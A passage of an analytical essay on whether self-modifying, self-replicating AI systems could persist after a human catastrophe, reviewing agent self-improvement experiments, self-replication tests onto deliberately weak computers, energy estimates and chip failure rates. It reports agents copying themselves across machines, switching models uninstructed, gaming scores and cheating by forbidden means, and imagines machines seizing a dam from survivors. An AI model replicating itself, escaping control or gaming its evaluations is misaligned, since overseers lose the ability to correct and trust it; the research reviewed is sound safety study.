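After a disaster, people would still have their hands, eyes and some memory of how their town worked. They would learn more slowly if they were hungry, isolated or short of teachers. Software might have a far better record of the town's pumps and could compare thousands of repair plans within minutes, but it would need power, and people or robots to test its plans.

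A farming village can also raise and teach another generation without a steel mill, let alone the chip factories that machines would need. So people could lose most modern technology and still keep adapting.

Survivors could also use the machines. A language model on a solar-powered laptop might explain how to rewind a transformer to someone who had never seen it done. In Henrich's model, it would fill the role of a skilled teacher, available to everyone and unaffected by the epidemic. As long as the laptop worked, some of the machines' advantage in storing knowledge would also help humans learn faster.

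## Tests of AI systems that copy and modify themselves

A language model doesn't need to change after a catastrophe to teach survivors how to rewind an electrical transformer. But machines that had to adapt without people would need to improve their own software and get it running on other computers. Researchers have tested both abilities since 2024, mostly in separate experiments, and the results have improved quickly.

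The parts of an AI agent that can change are the model's weights, which take a great deal of computing power to retrain, and the harness, which consists of the instructions, tools, memory and code that turn a model into a working agent. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of an agent that stops working because someone has renamed a field in a data log. Retraining the model might fix this but damage its other abilities. The agent could instead write a small converter, test it and keep it. The main experiments on self-modification have also changed the harness, not the weights.

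### Agents that rewrite their own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, their system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studies the records of its failures, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

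After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, up from 20 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents, and the system did worse when the researchers kept only the latest version. Lehman and Miikkulainen's simulated robots also benefited from ancestors that failed in unusual ways. The improvements also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5 percent of tasks with the evolved harness and 19 percent with the original one.

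*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test for new versions. A new harness has to do better than its parent overall, and its losses on individual tasks must stay below a fixed limit. A version that solved ten new tasks but failed eight that its parent had solved would probably be rejected, despite the net gain. The researchers, at the software company Salesforce, also kept the rejected versions in case a later one could use part of them.

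One test of DarwinX used WebArena-Infinity, which measures how well an agent can use ten web applications, including email and invoicing programs. The agent evolved on 300 practice tasks and was then tested on 1,260 new ones. Its success rate rose from 43.5 to 93.0 percent, although its underlying model, GPT-5.5, stayed the same. These figures count a task as failed if an audit found that the agent had solved it by forbidden means, such as changing an application's stored data directly. The audit rejected 120 of the original agent's successes and only 17 of the evolved agent's, so evolution had also reduced cheating.

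Much of this gain was catching up, because Salesforce had originally built the agent for coding, and an existing web-browsing harness already scored 86.1 percent with the same model. DarwinX also gained much less on TerminalWorld, a set of command-line tasks. Its score on practice tasks rose from about 50 percent to 100 percent, but it solved only 28 of 41 unseen tasks, up from 25, a difference that could easily be chance. A system relying only on its practice score could not have detected that it still failed about a third of new tasks.

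In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem with hidden tests. Their system, AIDE², improves an agent that does AI research. The agent sees one set of scores while it works, and the system uses a different set to decide whether to keep a change. Every version gets the same budget, so none can score higher just by using more computing power. In eight days AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that people had developed over two years. Two more runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

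AIDE² also made its agent less likely to raise its measured score without a matching real improvement, although nobody had selected for that. The share of such cases fell from 55 to 32 percent on a separate set of tasks. The evolved agent also repaired a scoring program that had been failing every case in a task whenever one case failed. This repair was helpful, but an agent that can edit its own scoring could also make it worse.

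| System | What varies | What new versions inherit | What selects | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and working methods | The parent's code | Coding scores, with a preference for agents with few offspring | The model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents |
| DarwinX | Instructions, tools, skills and control flow | The parent's harness and shared notes on what worked | Overall gains with limited losses | The model, the graders and the limit on losses |
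| AIDE² | The research agent's code | The code of the best agent so far | Average score on hidden tests | The models, the tests and the agent that writes the changes |

Newer systems provide for themselves some of what people supplied in earlier ones. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that can edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, much as Harris's lineage exponent does. An agent may also be able to switch to another existing model. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) reports that a testing lab saw this happen.

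### How fast the improvements came

AIDE² proposed a change about every two hours and accepted one about every 27 hours. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to make 80 new agents. Both made changes less than once an hour, but far more often than developers, who take three months to a year to train and release a model. At AIDE²'s rate of accepted changes, a thousand generations would take about three years, and the drive for dominance that Boudry discusses would take longer to evolve.

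Progress would speed up if agents that were better at their work were also better at improving agents. The evidence that they are is mixed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, gains tapered off quickly when the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that improved agents are better improvers. Srikanth and colleagues tested the idea more directly by putting an evolved agent in charge of AIDE². Over three runs each, the evolved agent averaged 0.780 and the human-built agent averaged 0.782. They call the comparison inconclusive, and more runs would have cost too much.

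The agents also learned a fairly narrow range of things. On another set of command-line tasks, DarwinX added seven skills to its agent. All seven were ways of checking the agent's work, and none added knowledge of a subject. The agent made better use of the knowledge already in its model, but after a catastrophe it would still have to find out what had changed.

Testing the candidates used most of AIDE²'s resources. Lin and colleagues hypothesize that a system's capacity to adapt grows with the computing power it uses for adapting. If so, a shortage of electricity would slow its adaptation.

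Changing the weights would use much more computing power. AI does a growing share of the programming involved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. But Claude did this work inside a company that paid for its electricity and could buy more chips.

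### Copying to other computers

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two openly available models had made working copies of themselves, one in 50 percent of trials and the other in 90 percent. A critique, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, found statistical gaps in the work. A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), defended testing self-replication from start to finish, because earlier evaluations had tested the necessary skills one at a time.

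RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations from the UK AI Security Institute, tests each skill separately. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at getting copies running and keeping them running. After a collapse, their strongest skills might be useless, since nobody would rent out computers or accept payment.

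The institute found no evidence that models try to replicate spontaneously. However, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure. A failing data centre might create similar pressure.

In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that current systems could not yet combine the abilities needed to escape human control over long periods in the real world. Three months later, Air and colleagues published tests in which a model had to copy a model to another computer and get it running there without human help. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. OpenAI's models went from zero to 33 percent in about seven months.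 The Claude and OpenAI models had to copy a smaller, openly available model because their own weights stay on company servers. The open models had to copy themselves, and the best of them also succeeded in 33 percent of attempts. All these figures exclude attempts in which the model refused.

The researchers deliberately made the target computers easy to break into, with no layers of defence, and the copies ran on expensive data-centre chips. In one demonstration, an open model copied itself from a computer in Canada to one in the United States, the new copy made another in Finland, and that copy made one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. If every copy made another at that pace, there would be a million after about 18 hours, provided a million suitable computers were available.

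Most attempts failed, though. When Air and colleagues tested a larger open model over several rounds, its success rate fell from 19 percent in the first round to 9 percent in the second and 6 percent in the third. A population grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before it stops working. At a 6 percent success rate, each copy would need at least 17 attempts to do that.

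The latest study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), looks at much cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman think small models may be only months away from being able to spread among household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. In their simplified tests, small models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. A larger open model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight computers in a test network in four out of five trials. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

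Critics say this was not self-replication. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) quotes the software executive Gregory Kurtzer, who argues that the researchers designed the tests to succeed. The eight computers imitated household devices and had an unprotected entry point. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because it was too big to run on them. KSL News' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* adds that the tests left out some security steps. The criticism is fair, and Zhou and Freeman describe the result as an upper limit on what would happen in the real world.

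Their separate test of speed may matter more after a catastrophe. They ran a model across 15 TV boxes at 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly a thousand words an hour (a token is about three-quarters of a word). DarwinX's agent typically used about 380,000 tokens on each of six command-line tasks that it had newly learned to solve. Such a population might be hard to get rid of, but at the TV boxes' speed each system would take more than 11 days to produce that many tokens. A task could take less time if some of the tokens were text the model read, because a model can read faster than it writes.

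### What would still work after a catastrophe

None of these tests combined copying with self-modification. In the copying tests, each copy inherited the weights unchanged, so selection had almost no variation to act on. The self-modification experiments produced plenty of variation, but a human-written program made the copies and allocated their computing time. An agent with both abilities seems feasible, since an altered harness is as easy to copy as the original.

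That agent would also need a model that survived. The Darwin Gödel Machine, DarwinX and AIDE² all depended on models running on the servers of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If the servers or the connection failed, the evolved harness would be useless without another model. Openly available models are less vulnerable because anyone can store one and run it offline. Many disks already hold copies, so a catastrophe would be unlikely to destroy them all.

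The tests are files too, so they could survive in much the same way. But a high score on SWE-bench would then show that a system could repair software that hardly anyone still used.

AIDE² offers some evidence that skills can carry over to unfamiliar problems. Srikanth and colleagues gave its evolved agents a weather-forecasting program to improve, although no task during their evolution had involved weather or physics. The evolved agents found nearly the same large improvement in every run, while the original agent and the human-built one found something comparable in one run at most. But the researchers had supplied the program, past weather data and a way to score the forecasts.

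A catastrophe could make copying easier in one way. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a company's network would probably attract attention. After a severe pandemic, there might be nobody watching the network, and many computers would be idle. The experts also said that a full copy of a large model requires a lot of resources. That would be a bigger problem after a collapse.

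A model cannot make new chips by copying itself, but copies at different sites would help it survive accidents that hit one place at a time. If each site had a 10 percent chance of lasting a year and the sites failed independently, copies at 44 sites would give a 99 percent chance that at least one lasted. If all 44 sites depended on the same power grid and failed together, the chance would be only 10 percent.

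## Estimates of the energy that evolution and computation require

Copies of a model at 44 sites would need electricity at every site. Several researchers have argued that intelligent machines would need more energy than anyone could supply, even with the grid intact. Some of them are referring to the energy needed to evolve intelligence from scratch, and others to the energy needed to run an intelligent machine, however it came to exist. A machine population might overcome one of these objections and not the other. For example, it might have enough energy to run intelligent machines that already exist but not enough to evolve intelligence from scratch.

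### What natural evolution used

In *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, tries to estimate how much energy the evolution of humans required. He wanted to counter the idea that artificial evolution would soon lead to superhuman machines.

Winfield's upper bound counts all the sunlight that living things have ever captured by photosynthesis. They now capture about 3,000 exajoules a year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). He applies this rate to the 390 million years since plants spread over the land, and half of it to the three billion years before that, when nearly all photosynthesis took place in the sea. The total is about 5.7 trillion exajoules, enough to supply humanity for more than ten billion years at the 2010 rate of 539 exajoules a year. But most of that energy went to organisms that were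 not our ancestors.

The lower bound counts only the energy used by our direct ancestors, in seven stages from single-celled organisms to hominids. For each stage, Winfield multiplies the energy an individual used before reproducing by the population size and the number of generations. He assumes, for example, that 1,000 hominids were alive at a time and that each used 8,500 kilojoules a day. He gives the total as about 8,000 exajoules, or 15 years of human energy use, but multiplying out his figures gives only about 790 exajoules, or roughly 18 months. Winfield admits that the population sizes are little more than guesses, and the estimate leaves out the plants and insects that our ancestors ate.

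The upper bound is about seven billion times the corrected lower bound, so we learn very little from them. Winfield thinks nobody can know how much of the rest of life had to evolve before humans could.

For artificial evolution, he starts with something researchers already do. To evolve a controller of perhaps 100 artificial neurons for a simulated robot, a program might test 100 robots in each of 1,000 generations. A desktop computer can do this in ten hours, using 2.5 kilowatt-hours. In general, the energy needed is:

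E = g × p × e

Here g is the number of generations, p is the population size and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one individual, in this case 90 joules. Winfield suggests that e could be 10 billion to a trillion times greater for a creature with as many neural connections as a human. If g and p stayed the same, the total energy would be between 0.09 and 9 exajoules. The higher figure is less than 2 percent of the energy humanity used in 2010.

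Winfield expects the true figure to be many orders of magnitude higher, because more complex creatures take longer to test and, he thinks, would have to evolve alongside whole ecosystems of other artificial creatures. That seems plausible, but his conclusion that the energy needed would be prohibitive depends almost entirely on this increase, which he doesn't estimate.

### Rerunning evolution on a computer

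*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) counts calculations instead of joules. It estimates how fast a computer would have to be to rerun the evolution of nervous systems in one year. Shulman and Bostrom assume that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, and multiply the total by ten to include other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating one neuron in real time takes about 1,000 operations a second in a very simple model and could take ten billion in a very detailed one. The computer would also have to fit a billion years of evolution into the year. They estimate that this would require 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer they knew of could perform 10¹⁶.

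Shulman and Bostrom doubt that engineers would need anything like this much. Evolution did not select specifically for intelligence, and much of the selection was for other things, such as success in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also kept producing the same lethal mutations. Avoiding such waste might reduce the requirement by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they see no good way to tell which. However, intelligence may have evolved on Earth only through extraordinary luck, in which case a single rerun of evolution would probably fail to produce it.

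The best-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when AI might transform the world. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes her assumption that our average ancestor had about as much brain as a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed 10,000 operations a second. She multiplies this by 10²¹ individuals alive at a time and by 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution to get 10⁴¹ operations. She gave this figure only 10 percent of the weight in her forecast, and others have used it as a rough upper limit.

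Sempere objects that brains respond to their surroundings, so a computer would have to simulate the surroundings too. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to estimate how much computation this would add. Running the computer game Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, which is negligible compared with 10⁴¹. Simulating every atom would take at least 10⁶⁰. They spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world in which intelligence might evolve and made little progress.

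They preferred to start from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and ask how many operations living things could have performed with it. Ege Erdil had already done this using the theoretical minimum energy for a calculation, with rough allowances for waste. Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of the human body or brain instead. The table converts Shulman and Bostrom's rate into a total for the year.

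| Estimate | What it counts | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | A simulation of all neurons over a billion years | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Cotra | The brain activity of our ancestors | 10⁴¹ |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | The Sun's energy, used as efficiently as a human body or brain | 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Erdil | The Sun's energy, used less efficiently than physics allows | 10⁴⁵ |

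According to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), the best chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule. At that efficiency, Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations would take ten billion exajoules, or about 19 million years of human energy use at the 2010 rate, which nobody could supply before or after a catastrophe.

### Starting from trained models

Surviving machines would not need to repeat evolution, because people have already trained models with much less computation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 model took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's estimate for evolution is 200 trillion times larger. Grok 4 didn't have to evolve eyes, nerves or language, because it learned from text that people had already written.

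Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that training every large model since 2020 had taken about 0.001 percent of the world's electricity. A catastrophe would not undo that training, and a model stored on a disk that is switched off uses no power.

The evolutionary objection would still apply to abilities that the models lacked. Suppose they had to work out how a robot with an unfamiliar gripper should replace a cooling pump. Evolving a controller in simulation might take little energy, as in Winfield's example, but testing it on a real pump would be slow. A search that used 100,000 ten-minute physical trials would take one robot nearly two years. Time and wear on the equipment would probably limit the search before energy did. Shulman and Bostrom similarly note that repeating important steps of evolution with real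 robots might take millions of years.

### The energy needed to run an intelligent machine

In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) ask how much power an intelligent machine would draw, leaving aside how it might come about. They argue that a machine can match human intelligence only by doing a similar amount of computation, and that computers do this far less efficiently than brains.

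Stiefel and Coggan's evidence is a detailed simulation of mouse brain tissue by the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which drew about 270 kilowatts to simulate ten million neurons. Scaled up to the 100 billion neurons of a human brain, it would draw 2.7 gigawatts, while a real brain uses about 12 watts. The simulation also took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity, so Stiefel and Coggan multiply the power ratio by 30,000. They conclude that brains are 27 trillion times as efficient as computers. Their own inputs give about 7 trillion, but the fourfold discrepancy barely affects the argument.

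They then put this ratio into what they call the Erasi equation, for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

E(brain) is the power of one brain, f is the efficiency ratio, G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine must match, and s is the factor by which it must surpass them. Stiefel and Coggan set s at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If G is eight billion, the machine would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, more than six trillion times the generating capacity of the United States. If G is 1, it would still need about 800 times that capacity. Stiefel and Coggan judged in 2023 that superintelligence was "highly unlikely in the foreseeable future" on existing kinds of computer.

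Nearly all of the result comes from f, which compares a brain with a computer simulating a brain in great detail. The same method would imply that a pocket calculator is impossible, because simulating all the neurons of someone doing long division would take a supercomputer. Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They accept that a less detailed simulation might be a thousand times more efficient, but they insist that even a clever program would need as much computation as a brain performs.

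*Energetics of the brain and AI*, by the researcher Anders Sandberg, criticises this kind of reasoning. It responds to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had claimed that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than ten terawatts, over half of all the power humanity then used. Sandberg points out that such an estimate can give almost any answer, depending on how many operations one assumes a brain performs. One popular model of a neuron needs 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond, while another that behaves much the same needs 13. Specialised chips can reduce the energy needed by another factor of ten or a hundred.

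Sandberg also argues that the level at which a system performs a task matters more than either of these savings. Sorting a list of a thousand items might take a person an hour, because they have to read, remember and move each one. A computer sorts the list almost instantly without imitating those steps. Sandberg does not conclude that machines must be more efficient than brains. A machine could use far more or far less energy than a brain to do the same mental work, and nobody can tell which from the brain's power consumption alone.

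The result of the Erasi equation depends heavily on f. Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would take about 100 watts on a chip with Forethought's figure for efficiency. Surpassing one person by a factor of three would then take 300 watts. Sandberg mentions a median estimate of 10¹⁸ operations a second, which would raise this to 300 kilowatts. Stiefel and Coggan's answer for one brain is 970 trillion watts, hundreds of times the power of the American grid. The equation cannot rule much out when its answers vary this widely.

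To take a dam from the people who depended on it, the machines would have to surpass only the survivors of the catastrophe, rather than eight billion people working together. Vermeer's hypothetical pandemic would leave about 800,000 people, scattered around the world and mostly unable to pool their knowledge.

### What AI has done since

AI systems have since become able to do much skilled work on ordinary chips. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an early 2026 Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's forecast, reports that they were handling tasks that take people hours and were about to reach tasks that take a day. By May 2026, Anthropic's model was writing most of the company's new code. Stiefel and Coggan might reply that programming is a limited domain, since they had already argued that success in such domains does not prove human-level intelligence. But the skills that surviving machines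 would need most, such as writing software and planning repairs, are also limited in this sense.

AI's power use has grown quickly. Lovins puts its average consumption in 2023 at about 3.3 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a worldwide figure of tens of gigawatts by July 2026, comparable to New York state, and finds that the power draw of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* reports that the largest training runs now draw over 100 megawatts, about twenty times as much as the one for GPT-3 in 2020. That is about ten million times less than Stiefel and Coggan's lower estimate.

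Epoch AI calculates that one chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven does in ten seconds. A 1,000-watt oven would use 10,000 joules in that time, which is about what a human brain uses in 14 minutes. A computer may therefore use less energy than a person's brain to answer a question that would take the person half an hour. An agent working on a long task makes many such queries, so its advantage would be smaller or might disappear.

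### How much more efficient computing could become

Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times as energy-efficient before reaching physical limits. Ordinary computing in general is limited by Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Forethought roughly calculates that this limit would allow about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, three million times the present figure. At that efficiency, even Cotra's rerun of evolution would take about 3,300 exajoules, or six years of human energy use at the 2010 rate.

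Better software could save much more. Forethought suggests that training could eventually need about a trillion times less computation for the same result. It compares the computation needed to train a hypothetical future model with that in a human childhood, then allows for the ways brains and schooling fall short of the ideal. Forethought describes this as a rough research note, and its range for software alone is a billion to a thousand trillion times.

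After a collapse, machines without a factory could not get more efficient chips, but they could still improve their software on old hardware. Astral Codex Ten reports that the efficiency of AI training has roughly tripled each year, while Cotra had expected gains of about 30 percent a year. If the tripling continued, a trillionfold improvement would take about 25 years, but survivors with a single rack of chips would surely progress more slowly.

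### A solar array after a collapse

Suppose the grid has collapsed but a solar array that produces one megawatt in full sun survives, along with a good supply of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Suppose also that night, cloud and winter reduce the array's average output to 20 percent of this, or 200 kilowatts.

Epoch AI lists a data centre at New Carlisle, in the United States, with 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and as much computing power as 700,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. That is about 1.6 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the other equipment. If cooling adds another 20 percent, each needs 1.9 kilowatts, and the array could run about 106 of them on average. If the 1.1 gigawatts already includes cooling, it could run 127. Keeping them running through 14 hours of darkness would require about 2.8 megawatt-hours of batteries. If soot from a nuclear war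 halved the sunlight, the array could run only about 53.

Winfield's figure of 8,500 kilojoules a day for a hominid is equivalent to 98 watts. The 200 kilowatts would therefore equal the food energy of about 2,000 people, and each accelerator that of about 19. This shows only how much more power an accelerator draws than a human body, because electricity can't replace food. If survivors kept the array, they could use the same power to raise water 50 metres for about 350,000 people, at 50 litres each a day, with a pump that was 50 percent efficient. They would therefore presumably object to using it for AI, unless the AI was helping to run the pumps.

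If a large model needed eight accelerators, the site's hundred could run 13 copies, each handling several requests at once. The copies could diagnose faults, write control software and test changes to their own tools. If the array powered ordinary desktop computers instead, it could run 800, enough to evolve about 1,900 of Winfield's simple robot controllers a day.

If training a new frontier model drew 100 megawatts for three months, it would use as much energy as the array produced in 125 years. At that rate, one AI generation would last about as long as five human ones, and the machines would lose most of their pre-collapse speed advantage. They could still adapt by changing their instructions and tools, or by retraining much smaller models. Software improvements might also shorten the wait considerably, if anyone could make them with so little computing power.

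A larger power source, such as a hydroelectric dam delivering a steady gigawatt, could run about 530,000 accelerators and their cooling. If enough of these accelerators were in one place, they could train a frontier model in the usual time. Few such dams exist, and human survivors would also want the electricity. Running a million accelerators on solar power would take about 9,400 arrays like the one above, connected by power lines that had been maintained.

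Energy therefore limits how many machines could keep running and how quickly they could produce better ones, but it does not rule the scenario out. A surviving array could power a small population of capable machines for years, as long as the chips, batteries and cooling pumps kept working.

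## Evidence on hardware failure and repair without people

Chips, batteries and pumps wear out, and at present people replace them. If nobody did, the machines might break down long before they had evolved into anything that could displace humans. Failure records from companies that run large AI clusters give a rough idea of how long the machines would last without repair.

### How often AI hardware fails

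The best-known record comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 accelerators. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of training, of which 47 were planned. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 percent of them. Faulty accelerators caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, the fast memory attached to them 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35.

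Surviving machines would probably cope better than this suggests. In training, all the accelerators work in step, so a single fault can stop the whole job. If they had been running separate copies of a model, most faults would have stopped only one copy. Even with these stoppages, Meta's training made progress more than 90 percent of the time, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times.

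*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 accelerators, which averaged 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. The equivalent figure for Llama 3 is about 3.8, assuming eight accelerators per server, so reliability seems to have improved. Memory had become the most common cause of interruptions, partly because engineers had already dealt with many of the faulty processors. By contrast, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) reports that memory on a supercomputer called Delta was over 30 times as reliable as the rest of the accelerator. The mix of faults evidently varies between sites, which would make it hard to choose the right spare parts in advance.

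Most of these systems recover automatically, but they don't repair the broken hardware. Meta's software finds the faulty server, removes it from the job and brings in a standby. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says software resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures in one deployment, but it also describes node failures, mostly from power faults, that the computer supplier had to fix. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, and many of those faults needed repair by the vendor. After a catastrophe there might be no vendor to make these repairs, and the standby servers would run out.

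Some faults are also hard to find. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven servers that were producing wrong numbers, in some cases without any error message. Engineers took several hours to several days to investigate each cause. In one case, 32 of a model's two trillion parameters suddenly jumped to enormous values. Meta now looks for such servers by running the same calculation repeatedly and comparing the results, which machines could presumably do for themselves. A population of machines that didn't check might copy the errors into its descendants.

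### How long a chip lasts

Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports an unnamed Google architect's claim that accelerators in heavy use last one to three years. Shilov also estimates an annual failure rate of about 9 percent from the Llama 3 record, in which accelerators and their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days. He counts every interruption as a dead chip, although some of those chips probably worked again after a restart.

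In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke disputes the three-year figure, which he traces to an interview service that pays insiders to answer questions and so rewards them for sounding confident. He notes that Google has reported running eight-year-old AI chips at full load, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 accelerators, which first went on sale in 2020. Companies often replace chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, so replacement dates are a poor guide to when the old chips would have failed.

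The best long-term data come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 accelerators from 2012 to 2019. Cold air entered its cabinets from below, so the lowest accelerators stayed coolest. Goedecke reads the published survival curves for the best-cooled section as showing that over 95 percent survived three years. After six years, over 90 percent had survived in the lowest positions and a little over 60 percent in the highest. For the same type of chip in the same section, those figures imply annual losses of about 1.7 percent in the lowest positions and 8 percent in the highest. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, which analysed more than 100,000 accelerator-years, also found that reliability depended strongly on how well heat escaped.

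But engineers had to rework Titan's accelerators three times, twice to fix the mechanical assembly and once to fix the circuit boards. Without them, a manufacturing defect might have ended the machine's life early. Even with them, about 22 percent of the 19,319 accelerators that *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses had at least one of the two main types of failure.

Old chips can still be dependable. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100 accelerators, a model released in about 2018, and ran it for a year. They recorded 58 incidents and fixed 50 with resets. The other eight required new parts: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one accelerator. They divide these eight failures by 128 to get an annual failure rate of 6.25 percent, but the rate for the accelerators alone was 0.8 percent. They had tested the accelerators beforehand and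 discarded the weak ones, so their sample was better than a random one.

People may cause some hardware failures. Between 2018 and 2020, Microsoft left 864 servers in a sealed, nitrogen-filled container on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, where nobody could repair them. The company reported that they failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparable group on land, and suggested that the dry nitrogen and having no people to bump into the equipment had helped. But the test lasted only two years, and the container got its electricity from shore.

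### What would be left after 25 years

If a fraction a of the machines fails each year and nobody replaces them, the number left after t years is:

N(t) = N₀(1 − a)^t

Here N₀ is the number that survived the catastrophe. The table applies the formula to three of the failure rates above.

| Annual loss | Basis | Left after 10 years | Left after 25 years | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | Titan's best-cooled positions | 84% | 65% | 40 years |
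| 9% | Llama 3 interruptions, each counted as a dead chip | 39% | 9% | 7 years |
| 22% | IBM's lower monthly rate, with no repairs | 9% | 0.2% | 3 years |

The 9 percent rate is only an illustration, but it is within the range of the evidence. At that rate, the solar array that began with 106 accelerators would have about 41 after ten years and ten after 25. Its number of copies of a large model would fall from 13 to five, and then to one.

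A larger stock of chips lasts longer, but not in proportion to its size. A site with the equivalent of 700,000 accelerators, like the one at New Carlisle, would take about 120 years to fall to its last eight, enough for one copy. Ten times as many chips would add only about 24 years. But even ten years would allow more than 3,000 changes at the rate AIDE² accepted improvements to its own code. Software therefore seems able to evolve before the machines break down. Hardware failure is a much stronger objection to the idea that machines could go on to displace people, since their numbers would keep falling.

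The formula generously assumes that the failure rate stays constant, but many parts fail more often as they age. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) cites a study of Google's hard disks in which the annual rate rose from 1.7 percent in the first year to more than 8.6 percent in the third. The formula also assumes that machines fail independently, but a single fault can stop many at once. If a data centre's cooling pump fails, it has only minutes before its chips overheat. The chips normally slow down and then switch themselves off, so they would probably survive, but all of them would stay off until something repaired the pump.

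Spare parts could postpone the decline. A site running 100 accelerators would lose about nine a year, so 225 spares would keep it at full strength for 25 years, provided that the spares did not deteriorate in storage. Lighter use would also help, because chips run cooler when they do less work, and machines short of electricity might have to run this way anyway. But the batteries and inverters that a solar array depends on often last only 10 to 15 years, so they might fail while most of the chips still worked.

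The machines would also need a way to move parts between servers. If a model can run only on a server whose eight accelerators all work, a 9 percent annual failure rate would leave only 47 percent of servers able to run it after one year, and about one in 1,900 after ten. By then, 39 percent of the accelerators would still work, and a robot that could take them out of broken servers and recombine them would make most of them usable. Software can do some of this without moving parts. Cao and colleagues spread one model over as many as 80 accelerators, each of which handled a different part of the calculation, so surviving accelerators in different servers could still work together as long as the network worked.

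### What different disasters do to electronics

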